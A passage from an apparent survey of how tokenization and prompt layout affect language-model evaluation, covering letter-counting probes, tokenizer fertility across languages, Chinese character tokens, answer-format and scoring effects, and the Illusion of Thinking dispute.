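These figures seem to conflict with Hiraoka and Inui, who found that a linear probe, the simplest kind, couldn't extract letters from embeddings at all. The 16-model study used only linear probes, but its words could consist of several tokens, and tokens from the test words could also appear in the probes' training data. A probe that has learned that the token "ing" ends in "g" can apply this to any new word ending in that token. The paper acknowledges this problem, which Hiraoka and Inui avoided by using only single tokens.

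### Right counts inside models with wrong answers

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* makes the bolder claim that models often compute the right letter count and then suppress it. The study gave small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models 10,000 questions whose answers were evenly split between one, two and three. The base models scored close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Yet at the last token of the word, a probe could read the correct count from most layers with over 80 per cent accuracy, whether or not the model answered correctly. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the probe's accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was below 80 per cent.

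To find out where the answer went wrong, the researchers used the logit lens. It applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer, as if processing ended there, to get a provisional probability for each answer. The final layer of Qwen2.5-3B raised the probability of its habitual answer, "1", by about 30 per cent. In Llama 3.2 3B, which answered almost at random, the increase was 7 per cent. Larger and instruction-tuned versions showed the same pattern.

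The 16-model study weakens the first half of this claim, that the models had computed the count. Words that contain the same letter three times are usually long, so length predicts the count. In the study's first set of counting questions, guessing from length alone was right 44 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for always choosing the most common answer. The study's probes beat the best shortcut in only 2 of the 16 models.

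With the lengths balanced, shortcuts still reached 61 per cent, because words without a repeated letter can only have a count of one and half of the questions with the answer three were about the letter "e". The researchers then restricted the set to words with exactly two repeated letters and balanced the letters in the questions, which brought the best shortcut down to 40 per cent. With three examples in the prompt, the probes now beat that shortcut in 14 of the 16 models, by up to 26 percentage points.

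The suppression study did not control for length. It kept the probe's training words separate from its test words and argued that this made further controls unnecessary. Separating the words prevents the probe from memorising them, but it could still learn a rule such as "long words have higher counts", which works on new words too. Some of the 80 per cent must be suspect for this reason, though nobody can say how much, because the two studies used different words and trained their probes differently.

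The models still hold real information about counts. But the probe found about half of this signal even when the prompt mentioned the word and the letter without asking for a count. That half reflects a property of the word rather than an answer the model worked out.

The evidence for suppression also has a weakness. The logit-lens analysis used about 100 questions that the model got wrong, and measured the probability of the model's answer minus that of the correct one. Because the model's final answer was wrong, this difference must end up positive, so it must grow at some point. It would grow in the same way if the network had never computed a count and its late layers simply favored "1" by default. Better evidence comes from copying activations between prompts. When the researchers took the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in Qwen2.5-3B's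 final layer from a prompt with the right word or letter and copied it into a prompt with the wrong word or letter, the correct answer became less likely. This result is causal, and the criticism of the probes doesn't affect it, but the effect is modest and concerns one head in one model.

The claim that larger models do no better holds for counting, within limits. In the 16-model study, probes beat the models' own answers on the corrected questions by 10 to 15 percentage points at every size. For other letter questions, the late layers of larger models add information. When the prompt asked for a word's last letter, the letter was harder to recover from the answer position than from the word's own tokens in Qwen3 0.6B, but easier in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. GPT-4o, which is probably larger still, usually counted letters correctly without written reasoning, so late suppression can't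 be inevitable in language models.

Hou and colleagues trained probes to read letter counts from Qwen2.5 7B and found that the results depended heavily on whether the text consisted of normal words, misspelled words or random letters. They suggest that this partly explains why models have more trouble with misspellings and random strings.

### When a model "knows it but does not say it"

Saying that a model "knows" the letters in a token can describe very different situations. In the weakest case, a probe, which is a classifier outside the model, can predict the right answer from the model's activations. That alone shows little about the model's ability to spell, since a lookup table could recover a token's spelling from its ID number. Comparing probes with the model's own answers is also uneven. In the 16-model study, the probes learned from hundreds of labelled examples while the model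 saw three, so the gap of 10 to 15 points doesn't measure hidden skill.

Saying that a model knows a token's letters means more if the model itself can produce them in another format. LLaMA 3 8B spells out nearly all of its tokens correctly, so a low score on a direct question about their letters may be weak evidence about its spelling. The prompt a tester uses to show this kind of unused knowledge also lets a user exploit it.

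Further training can also reveal what a model already knows about letters, but it may teach the skill instead. To tell which happened, evaluators can give the same training to a comparison model. In the experiment by Sims and colleagues, identical training on letter questions succeeded with one model and failed with the other, so the successful model must have learned something useful in its earlier training. The distinction matters less when forecasting what other people could do with a model whose weights are public, because they could run the 2,000 training steps themselves.

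If a probe detects letter information in a model that fails a task, and the result survives the controls, that is a reason to try other prompts or further training before concluding that the model lacks the ability. A negative result is a weak reason to skip those steps, because the probe may be too simple. Hiraoka and Inui found no letters in embeddings with a linear probe, but a slightly more complex probe correctly identified the first letter from the same embeddings four times out of five.

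## Languages split into more tokens

A tokenizer may keep an English word whole, which hides its letters from the model, but cut words in many other languages into many short pieces, sometimes smaller than a letter. Models also tend to score lower in these languages. The extra tokens may be part of the reason, but models have usually learned from much less text in them, and the test questions are often translations, which can contain errors.

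### Fertility

Fertility is the number of tokens in a text divided by the number of words:

F = N / W.

OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o*, the announcement of that model, compared its new tokenizer with the previous one on a short greeting in 20 languages. In the greeting, the model gives its name, says that it is a new type of language model and adds that it is nice to meet you. Counting words by the spaces between them gives these fertilities:

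| Language | Words | Tokens, old tokenizer | Fertility | Tokens, GPT-4o | Fertility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17 | 27 | 1.6 | 24 | 1.4 |
| Gujarati | 16 | 145 | 9.1 | 33 | 2.1 |
| Telugu | 14 | 159 | 11.4 | 45 | 3.2 |

The Gujarati greeting has about 90 characters, so the old tokenizer used more tokens than characters. Computers store an English letter as one byte but a Gujarati or Telugu letter as three. A tokenizer that has learned few merges for a script leaves many of those bytes as separate tokens.

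Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured fertility on a large set of sentences translated into African languages. GPT-4o's tokenizer averaged 1.22 tokens per word in English, 1.87 in Swahili, 2.75 in Zulu and 8.97 in Amharic, which has its own script. With the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 4, Amharic averaged only 3.04. High fertility therefore results largely from how the developer built the vocabulary.

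Languages also differ in how much they put into a word. Finnish uses endings where English uses separate words such as "in" and "from", so a Finnish word would probably need more tokens even with an ideal tokenizer. Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, found averages of 2.99 tokens per word for Finnish and 2.71 for Hungarian across six tokenizers, against 1.23 for English. But a text may also need fewer words in such a language, so comparing fertilities can exaggerate how many more tokens it takes. In the table, GPT-4o's fertility for Telugu is 2.3 times that for English, but the Telugu greeting has only 1.9 times as many tokens because it has fewer words.

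Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese don't put spaces between words, so their fertility, the average number of tokens per word, depends on how the researcher defines a word. Averages can also mislead. In *Beyond Fertility*, Nayeem, Alqahtani and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5 had the highest Chinese fertility of six tokenizers, at 2.40, yet was one of the two that kept the most common Chinese words whole.

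### How extra tokens could lower a score

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can read at once. At the fertilities Somide measured, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 words of English but only 14,000 of Amharic. A 20,000-word test document would therefore fit in English, but the Amharic version would have to be cut, which might remove the passage that contains the answer.

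Limits on answer length work in the same way. A limit of 500 tokens allows about 410 words of English but only 56 of Amharic, so a model answering in Amharic might solve a problem correctly but run out of tokens before stating the result. The scoring program would then mark the answer wrong.

Neither limit matters much for short multiple-choice questions that the model answers with one letter, and most of the evidence on fertility and accuracy comes from such questions. Extra tokens would have to lower accuracy on these questions in another way, by giving the model less useful units to learn from. Ovcharov shows how tokenizers split the Ukrainian word for "responsibility", *vidpovidalnist* (transliterated here). Llama 3.3 uses four tokens, vid+povid+al+nist, while Qwen3 uses nine, v+i+d+pov+i+d+aln+i+st. A token such as "i" appears in thousands of unrelated words, so the model has to work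 out the word's meaning from the combination of tokens, which it may do badly for words it has rarely seen.

Some evidence suggests that models predict a string more easily when it has its own token. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) cites an experiment in which representing a string as one token instead of two raised the probability a model assigned to it by up to 17 times. But it also cites a study of models trained with different tokenizers, in which fertility (the average number of tokens per word) did not reliably predict performance.

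### Fertility and training data

Developers build a tokenizer from a sample of text. A language that is rare in the sample gets few merges and so has high fertility. It is usually also rare in the model's training text, so the model learns less of its vocabulary and grammar. Higher fertility would therefore correlate with lower accuracy even if the extra tokens did no harm.

The largest study of the question, *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), does not resolve this problem. It tested 11 models on AfriMMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on five subjects in 16 African languages. The researchers could compute fertility for ten of the models, which gave 50 combinations of model and subject. In all 50, accuracy was lower in languages with higher fertility. The relationship was statistically significant in 24 combinations, and in 12 after correction for multiple tests.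 In those 12, each additional token per word was associated with accuracy lower by 8 to 18.5 percentage points.

Fifty results in the same direction are weaker evidence than fifty independent results would be, because they all involve the same few languages. If models know little Wolof, for example, their Wolof scores will be lower in every subject. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of fertility from that of the amount of training data.

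Somide found no clear relationship for GPT-4o in 15 African languages. The correlation between average accuracy on three tests and the number of tokens per word relative to English was 0.039. These are some of the languages:

| Language | Tokens per word, relative to English | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1.54 | 74.4% |
| Hausa | 1.35 | 69.1% |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 59.3% |
| Lingala | 1.48 | 45.2% |
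| Wolof | 1.52 | 37.0% |

Wolof and Swahili have almost the same fertility, but their scores differ by 37 points. Amharic has nearly five times the fertility of Wolof and a much higher score. Somide attributes these differences to training data. This is plausible, since far more text exists in Swahili than in Wolof, but the analysis did not include a measure of training data.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Somide's correlation is based on only 15 languages, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to 0.54. Lundin and colleagues found five correlations for GPT-4o, between −0.29 and −0.50, and four of them lie inside that interval. Somide's result shows that models can score reasonably well on languages with high fertility, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect of fertility on scores.

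*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) included both fertility and training data, estimating the latter from each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The study measured a pattern in Qwen3-32B's activations associated with its role as an assistant, across 30 languages. The pattern was stronger in languages with a larger share of web text, and this relationship remained after adjusting for fertility. The result concerns activations rather than correct answers, but a study of accuracy could include both causes in the same way.

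Another approach is to compare models within one language. Ovcharov (2026), in *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text*, asked seven models to classify the outcomes of 273 court decisions. Qwen3 235B used 3.89 tokens per word and got 93.8 per cent right, while Llama 4 Maverick used 2.43 and got 91.2 per cent. Qwen3 32B, which has the same tokenizer as Qwen3 235B, got 86.8 per cent. Other differences between the models mattered more than the number of tokens per word. The test was not very sensitive, though, because a program that always answered "granted" would have scored 84 per cent.

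The results of Lundin and colleagues allow a similar comparison between DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1, which use the same tokenizer. Their English scores were close, at 88.4 and 90.0 per cent, but in the African languages V3 averaged 54.0 per cent and R1 67.1. The gap between English and the African languages was therefore about a third smaller for R1, even though fertility was the same. R1 had extra training as well as more time to reason, so this doesn't show that V3 could have reached the same score with a better prompt.

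### Different splits in 27 languages

Zheng and colleagues used English text in the forced-split experiments described earlier, which found that models kept most of their accuracy. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the idea in 27 languages with six tests, covering school science, mathematics, reading and general knowledge. They split the whole question, including the instructions and answer options, into tokens in a new way. The text stayed the same, so the two conditions did not differ in the amount of training data or the quality of the translation.

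| Model | Average score, canonical split | Relative drop, random splits | Relative drop, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9% | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.7% | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.4% | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B's losses were about twice as large as in the English experiments. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tests and chose their random splits differently, but English was also among the most stable languages in Ghosh and Jyothi's results.

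Random splits usually produce more tokens, which could lower the score by itself, so Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one test with splits at most 5 per cent longer than the canonical one. Average accuracy across 24 languages still fell from 78.3 to 75.5 per cent. Accuracy fell by 7.8 points in Hungarian and by 0.1 in English. The position of the token boundaries therefore matters even when length barely changes. Fully random splits caused a larger average drop, but they also changed more boundaries.

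Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that changing how text is split into tokens affects models more in languages that their tokenizers already fragment heavily. Their most direct evidence comes from individual questions in four languages. Among questions with the same result under the canonical split, those with more tokens per word were more likely to be answered incorrectly under a new one. This relationship was fairly strong in English and Chinese but weak in Basque and Italian. The study did not separate the effect of fragmentation from that of other differences between languages, such as the amount of training data.

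The main analysis had to exclude nine languages: Armenian, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Tamil and Telugu. Qwen's tokenizer already splits text in these languages almost into single characters, so few other splits exist. For a typical Gujarati sentence, Qwen's vocabulary allows about 13 splits, while Gemma's allows a 60-digit number of them. Llama also doesn't officially support these languages.

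A small drop can be misleading, as separate results for some of the excluded languages show. On school science questions in Bengali, splitting the text into single characters lowered Qwen's score from 57.7 to 53.0 per cent and Gemma's from 65.6 to 47.0. Qwen's score fell less because its usual input was already close to single characters, so the smaller drop doesn't show that Qwen is more robust. Gemma's tokenizer normally splits Bengali less finely, so its input changed more, and it scored higher than Qwen with the canonical split.

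As in the English experiments, the new splits were unfamiliar to the models, so these drops don't show whether the usual tokens lower scores in languages split into more tokens per word.

### Chinese characters that share bytes

More tokens are not always worse, and a word's tokens can affect its apparent meaning. Haslett (2025) studied both effects in Chinese in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*. Most Chinese characters contain a semantic radical, a part that often hints at the character's meaning. The characters for "tea" (茶) and "stem" (茎), for example, both contain the radical for "grass".

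Computers usually store a Chinese character as three bytes. The standard list of characters is sorted by radical, so characters with the same radical often begin with the same two bytes. If a tokenizer splits a character, the character's first token is therefore a clue to its radical. Two characters that begin with the same GPT-4 token share a radical about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for random pairs.

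A shared first token doesn't always mean a shared radical. The characters for "camel" (骆) and "tailbone" (骶) begin with the same GPT-4o token, but the first has the radical for "horse" and the second has the radical for "bone". Haslett asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B whether pairs of characters had the same radical, using pairs that shared a radical, a first token, both or neither. A shared first token made all three models more likely to answer yes. GPT-4o and Llama answered yes more often to pairs that shared only a first token than to pairs that shared only a radical.

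The effect also appeared when the question didn't mention radicals. When asked to rate how similar two characters were in meaning from 1 to 5, the models gave higher ratings to pairs with the same first token. The increase was about 0.3 points for GPT-4o and 0.7 for Llama, after adjusting for whether the characters shared a radical and for their similarity in meaning as measured by a separate word-vector model. Since all the characters came from one language, a general shortage of Chinese training text cannot explain the difference.

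Haslett then compared characters that were one token with characters split into three. When two characters had the same radical, GPT-4 gave the correct answer a probability of 99 per cent if they had three tokens each but only 22 per cent if each was a single token. The single-token characters were more common, so familiarity should have made them easier. When a character is a single token, the model's input doesn't show the bytes it shares with other characters, much as a single token for a word doesn't show its letters. A tokenizer with lower fertility can therefore make a task harder if the answer depends on information within a token.

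Similar errors occurred with word endings in 12 European languages. In one English item, the models had to pick the odd one out from "fermenting", "professing", "captioning", "enveloping" and "whimpering". All five end in "-ing", but GPT-4's final token is "ing" for the first four and "pering" for the last. Across such items, GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked the word with the different final token 34 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. Haslett's tasks used isolated words and characters, so errors may be rarer in ordinary exam questions, where sentences provide more evidence about meaning.

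### Building a more equal tokenizer

The most direct way to separate the effects of fertility from those of training data is to train two models on the same data with different tokenizers. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) did this with a tokenizer designed to treat languages more equally.

Ordinary BPE merges the most frequent pair in the whole corpus, which favours languages with a lot of text. At each step, the parity-aware version finds the language that the current vocabulary compresses worst by counting the tokens needed for the same sentences translated into every language. It then merges the most frequent pair in that language's part of the corpus and applies the merge to all languages. If Tamil has the longest token sequences at one step, the next merge comes from Tamil text, and the one after that may come from another language.

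Foroutan and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when the translated text takes the same number of tokens in every language and approaches 1 as the differences grow. In a test with 30 languages, the new method lowered the coefficient from 0.064 to 0.007. Overall compression hardly changed, so the method mostly shifted vocabulary from well-served languages to poorly served ones.

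They then trained models with 3 billion parameters and compared them on 12 benchmarks in 22 languages. For the parity-aware models, they used a compromise version of the tokenizer, with half the merges chosen in the ordinary way. The average score rose in 14 languages, fell in 6 and stayed the same in 2. Most of the differences were smaller than the standard error, which suggests that equal treatment does little harm to accuracy but does not show that it improves it.

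This is weak evidence that fertility is harmless. The ordinary tokenizer in the experiment was already fairly equal across languages, so there was little inequality to remove. The models were also small, and many of their scores were close to chance. In Bengali, the model with the ordinary tokenizer scored 24.95 per cent, where random guessing would score 25. A better tokenizer could hardly raise scores on questions that a model of this size can't answer in any language.

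### Translation errors and gaps between languages

Most multilingual tests are translations of English ones, and translation can change a question's difficulty. If an economics question offers "rent" and "lease" as separate options and the translator uses the same word for both, the question has two identical options, but the scoring program accepts only one. Translating a technical term literally can also make a routine question confusing. Professional translators who are native speakers translated AfriMMLU, and others checked the quality, so such errors are less likely but still possible.

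Comparison with a stronger model can put an upper limit on how much of a gap translation could explain. In microeconomics, Llama 3.1 405B scored 97 per cent in English and averaged 40.5 per cent in the African languages. OpenAI's o1 averaged 75.4 per cent on the same translated questions. Apart from some lucky guesses, the questions o1 got right must still have been answerable after translation. At least 35 points of Llama's 56.5-point gap therefore need another explanation, although awkward wording may still have made some of those questions harder for Llama than for o1.

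Bilingual experts can check the remaining questions by answering both versions. If they too fail the translated version, the fault is probably in the translation. Tests written in the original language, as with the Ukrainian court decisions, avoid translation errors but have no English version for comparison. To isolate the tokenizer's effect, researchers have to either keep the translated text fixed and change only the tokens, as Ghosh and Jyothi did, or train models with different tokenizers and give them the same questions, as Foroutan and colleagues did.

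The interpretation of a score gap between languages depends on the claim being tested. If a company wants to know how well a model will answer economics questions that people ask in Yoruba, the Yoruba score is the relevant measure, whatever its cause. If the claim is that the model doesn't know economics, a high English score contradicts it. The low Yoruba score then shows that the model has trouble using its knowledge of economics in Yoruba, but the gap alone isn't enough to determine whether tokenization, training data or translation is responsible.

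The English score may also be too high. Many English benchmarks have been online for years, so a model may have memorised some of the answers, and translating the questions may remove part of that advantage. To test both possibilities, a tester can write new questions, give them to the model in each language, and then let it translate the non-English versions into English before it answers. If translating first raises the score, the original result understated what the model could do, which also gives safety testers a reason to try more than one language.

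## How the layout of a question changes the score

A model's score can change when the layout of a question changes but the words stay the same. The punctuation after "Question", the labels on the answer options and the character that separates worked examples can all affect the score. Testers usually make these choices once and apply them to every model.

### Sampling equivalent formats

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, a tool for measuring how much a question's layout changes the score. It assembles question formats from parts. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage" or "Answer", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Lists of options also have a numbering style and punctuation for the labels, such as brackets or full stops.

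Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors. For example, one might use "Question:" with options "A)" and "B)", while the other uses "QUESTION-" with options "1." and "2.". The wording of the instructions and worked examples stays the same.

Testing every format on every question would take too much computation, so FormatSpread samples formats at random and divides a fixed budget of test questions among them. It keeps an estimate of each format's accuracy, which becomes more precise as results come in. In each round, it draws one plausible accuracy per format from these estimates and tests the format with the highest draw on the next batch of questions. Poor formats soon stop receiving questions. FormatSpread uses half the budget to find the best format in this way and half to find the worst. The spread is the difference between their accuracies.

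With ten formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The commonly quoted figure of 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, is the extreme case. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 across 320 formats. The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning.

Layout could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14 per cent chance that the other would lead by at least two points in a different format. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so giving all models the same format does not guarantee a fair comparison. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends reporting rankings that change with the format as dependent on the test procedure.

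### Newer models and the scoring method

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character between worked examples. They tried 30 characters, including commas, hash signs and line breaks. These are the lowest and highest scores on MMLU, the collection of exam questions:

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% (&) | 52.0% (line break) |
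| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.5% (#) | 65.0% (!) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.8% (?) | 60.2% (!) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 80.2% (!) |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% (?) | 78.6% (@) |

GPT-4o's range is the widest, but 27 of its 30 scores lie between 65 and 79 per cent. Its lowest score may also be too low because the scoring program missed some correct answers. Su and colleagues scored the open models by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, but for GPT-4o they had to extract a letter from its written reply, and they wrote their own extraction rule after the standard one failed.

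Su and colleagues' set-up may also have made the open models unusually fragile, because it left no space between "Answer:" and the answer letter, where the testing software normally puts one. Llama 3.1 8B scored at most 52 per cent in this set-up, compared with 68.2 per cent on MMLU in Zheng and colleagues' experiments with forced splits.

The models apparently did not reliably detect where one example ended and the next began. When Su and colleagues added a line naming the separator, Qwen's average score rose from 49.7 to 63.9 per cent. The separator mattered less on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where changing it moved the open models' scores by 2 to 10 points. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model that Su and colleagues had trained further on ordinary instructions scored between 57.0 and 58.1 per cent on MMLU, whichever of the 30 characters was used as the separator.

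Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, repeated the FormatSpread approach on eight newer open models and 52 tasks, and compared two ways of scoring. One took the option to which the model gave the highest probability. The other let the model write an answer and required it to match the key exactly, apart from minor tidying. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, plus or minus two standard deviations across formats:

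| Model | Written answer | Most probable option |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 55 ± 32 | 66 ± 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 ± 11 | 63 ± 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63 ± 14 | 67 ± 4 |

For Gemma, layout mattered about ten times as much when scoring required an exact match. Much of the variation probably came from whether the model wrote its answer in the expected form.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates that varied both wording and layout. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates when they scored it by comparing the probabilities it gave the answer options. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when Gemma 2 wrote out its answer and a second language model judged whether it meant the same as the correct answer.

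The two studies are compatible if the instability comes from accepting only one narrow form of answer. Exact matching rejects a correct answer that is worded differently, and comparing option probabilities doesn't let the model answer in its own words. A judge that accepts different wordings avoids both problems. A well-written program that checked whether two mathematical expressions were equivalent also avoided them, and it gave model rankings about as stable as the judge's.

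Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artefact of scoring. This holds for total scores, but less so for individual questions. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. For 73 per cent of the questions, the answers were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. The share was only 52 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Where the template did change the verdict, the gains and losses largely cancelled out in the total score.

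Testers often have to score the newest models on their written answers because token probabilities aren't available. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) reports that, of four leading laboratories checked in July 2026, only OpenAI still returned token probabilities for its newest models.

### Writing a grid as text

Grid puzzles have no natural written form, so a tester has to invent one. François Chollet introduced a set of these puzzles in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which is unrelated to ARC-Challenge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

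Testers usually write the ten colours as the digits 0 to 9. Here is how GPT-4's tokenizer splits a grid with the rows 006, 040 and 300 in three notations, with vertical bars marking the token boundaries:

| Notation | First row as text | First row as tokens | Tokens in the whole grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separators | 006 | 006 | 5 |
| Commas | 0,0,6 | 0 \| , \| 0 \| , \| 6 | 17 |
| Spaces | 0 0 6 | 0 \| space \| 0 \| space \| 6 | 17 |

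The totals include two line breaks. Without separators, one token covers three cells, which can hide a simple movement. In a seven-cell row, the object 456 might appear as 0004560, which becomes the tokens 000, 456 and 0. Moving the object one cell to the right gives 0000456, which becomes 000, 045 and 6. A person still sees the same object, but the token 456 has disappeared.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, tested this on 50 of the easier puzzles. GPT-4 solved 5 with unseparated digits and 11 with a vertical bar between cells. When the prompt also included worked solutions to two other puzzles, it solved 9 and 12, respectively. Both differences fit the tokenization explanation, but gaps of six and three puzzles could be partly due to chance.

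Even when each cell has its own token, neighbouring cells in a column are a whole row apart in the text. Xu and colleagues rotated puzzles by 90 degrees, so that horizontal objects became vertical, and GPT-4 did much worse on the vertical versions. When another program first converted the grids into lists of objects, GPT-4 solved 23 of the 50 puzzles, up from 13 with the best grid notation. But finding the objects is part of the puzzle, so the program had already done part of the task.

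Later solvers gave each cell one token and showed the model each puzzle in several orientations. In *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024) put spaces between the digits because OpenAI's older tokenizer merges each space with the digit after it. GPT-4 solved 59 of 400 puzzles on its first attempt. It solved 85 when given three attempts and rotated and transposed versions, though the extra attempts would have raised the score even without the new orientations.

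Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), who won the 2024 ARC competition on Kaggle, a site for machine learning contests, describe their method in *Product of Experts with LLMs*. They cut their model's vocabulary from over 120,000 tokens to 64, which made it impossible for two cells to merge into one token. Their published comparison measures the effect of the other parts of the method but not of this change. Using 16 versions of each puzzle, with rotations, reflections, new colours and reordered examples, raised the share solved from 44.5 to 62.5 per cent. That gain also includes the benefit of choosing from more candidate answers.

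Notation still mattered for stronger models. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) built a solver for the harder second version of the test from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and compared nine notations, including comma-separated values, XML tags, Python lists and coordinates of the coloured cells. Comma-separated values worked best, and poor choices lowered performance by about 10 per cent. Compact notations that are hard for models to write, such as coordinates, did much worse, so some of the loss probably came from writing the answer rather than reading the puzzle.

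The layout that suits people may be the worst one for a model. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 100 ARC puzzles. The model solved 19 when the puzzles were presented as text, but at most one when they were presented only as pictures. This has changed with newer models, and in Land's system, picture prompts produced the only correct answer to several puzzles.

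### Labels and the space before a letter

The brackets around an option label can affect a score. In June 2023, the researcher Armen Aghajanyan said that an internal model gained 6 to 10 points on MMLU when the options had labels such as "(a)" instead of "a". He gave no further details of the test. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (2024) quotes his remark in a reference.

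Researchers have looked more closely at the space before the answer letter. Many multiple-choice prompts end with "Answer:", and the tester compares the probabilities of the possible next tokens. The tester can treat the space as part of the answer and compare " A" with " B", or put it at the end of the prompt and compare "A" with "B". The full text is the same either way, but it is split into different tokens.

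Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that tokenizing the space before the answer letter together with the letter, rather than separately, changed accuracy by up to 11 per cent and changed the ranking of the models. Keeping them together consistently worked better. Tokenizers usually join the space to the letter, so a prompt that ends in a space forces a token boundary that the model has rarely seen.

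### Correct answers that a program rejects

Scoring programs can also lower results across a whole leaderboard. In February 2025, Hugging Face rescored the mathematics section of its Open LLM Leaderboard with a new program called Math-Verify. The old program expected the answer in a fixed closing sentence and often failed to recognise equivalent expressions. Models that put their answers in a box, as mathematical texts often do, could lose credit.

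Math-Verify changed only how answers were graded. Across 3,751 models, it recognized an average of 61 more correct answers per model, raising the average score by 4.66 percentage points. The scores of DeepSeek models nearly tripled because those models gave their answers in boxed form. Applying the average correction to every model would not have fixed the error, because its size depended on how each model wrote its answers.

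### Required formats and length limits

An answer format can also make a model reason worse. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models 100 hard competition problems and asked for the solution in free text or in JSON, a data format with named fields. The JSON instructions were long and asked for extra details, such as a list of known values. Fan therefore added a third condition that asked for the same details in ordinary prose. These are the percentages of correct answers:

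| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Sonnet and Haiku score similarly on mathematics in free text, but a test that used only JSON would have put them 36 points apart. Most of Haiku's loss came from answers that reached the length limit before they were finished. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points in JSON even with four times the limit and no unfinished answers, so the length limit doesn't explain its loss. When Haiku reasoned freely first and then converted the result to JSON, it recovered about 80 per cent of its loss.

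Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model that Fan tested, dropped from 96.2 to 91.0 per cent on problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition, when it had to give structured answers. Fan concludes that structured answers also lower the scores of leading models when the problems are hard enough. The drop is seven problems out of 133, which is much weaker evidence than the results for Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

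### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In June 2025, a disagreement over answer format drew wide attention. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to write out every move. Their accuracy was high on small puzzles and collapsed to zero on larger ones, which Shojaee and colleagues took as evidence of a basic limit on reasoning.

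Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the Tower of Hanoi test did not separate reasoning from writing out long lists of moves. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023 moves and 15 disks need 32,767. Some models had written that they were cutting the list short because of its length. When Lawsen asked for a program to print the 15-disk solution, models answered correctly in a few thousand tokens.

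One wrong move also makes the whole answer wrong, so a model with an independent 99.9 per cent chance of getting each move right will complete the ten-disk puzzle in 36 per cent of attempts.

Lawsen's most damaging point was about another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left together. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution. The Apple test included such cases and scored the models as failing them.

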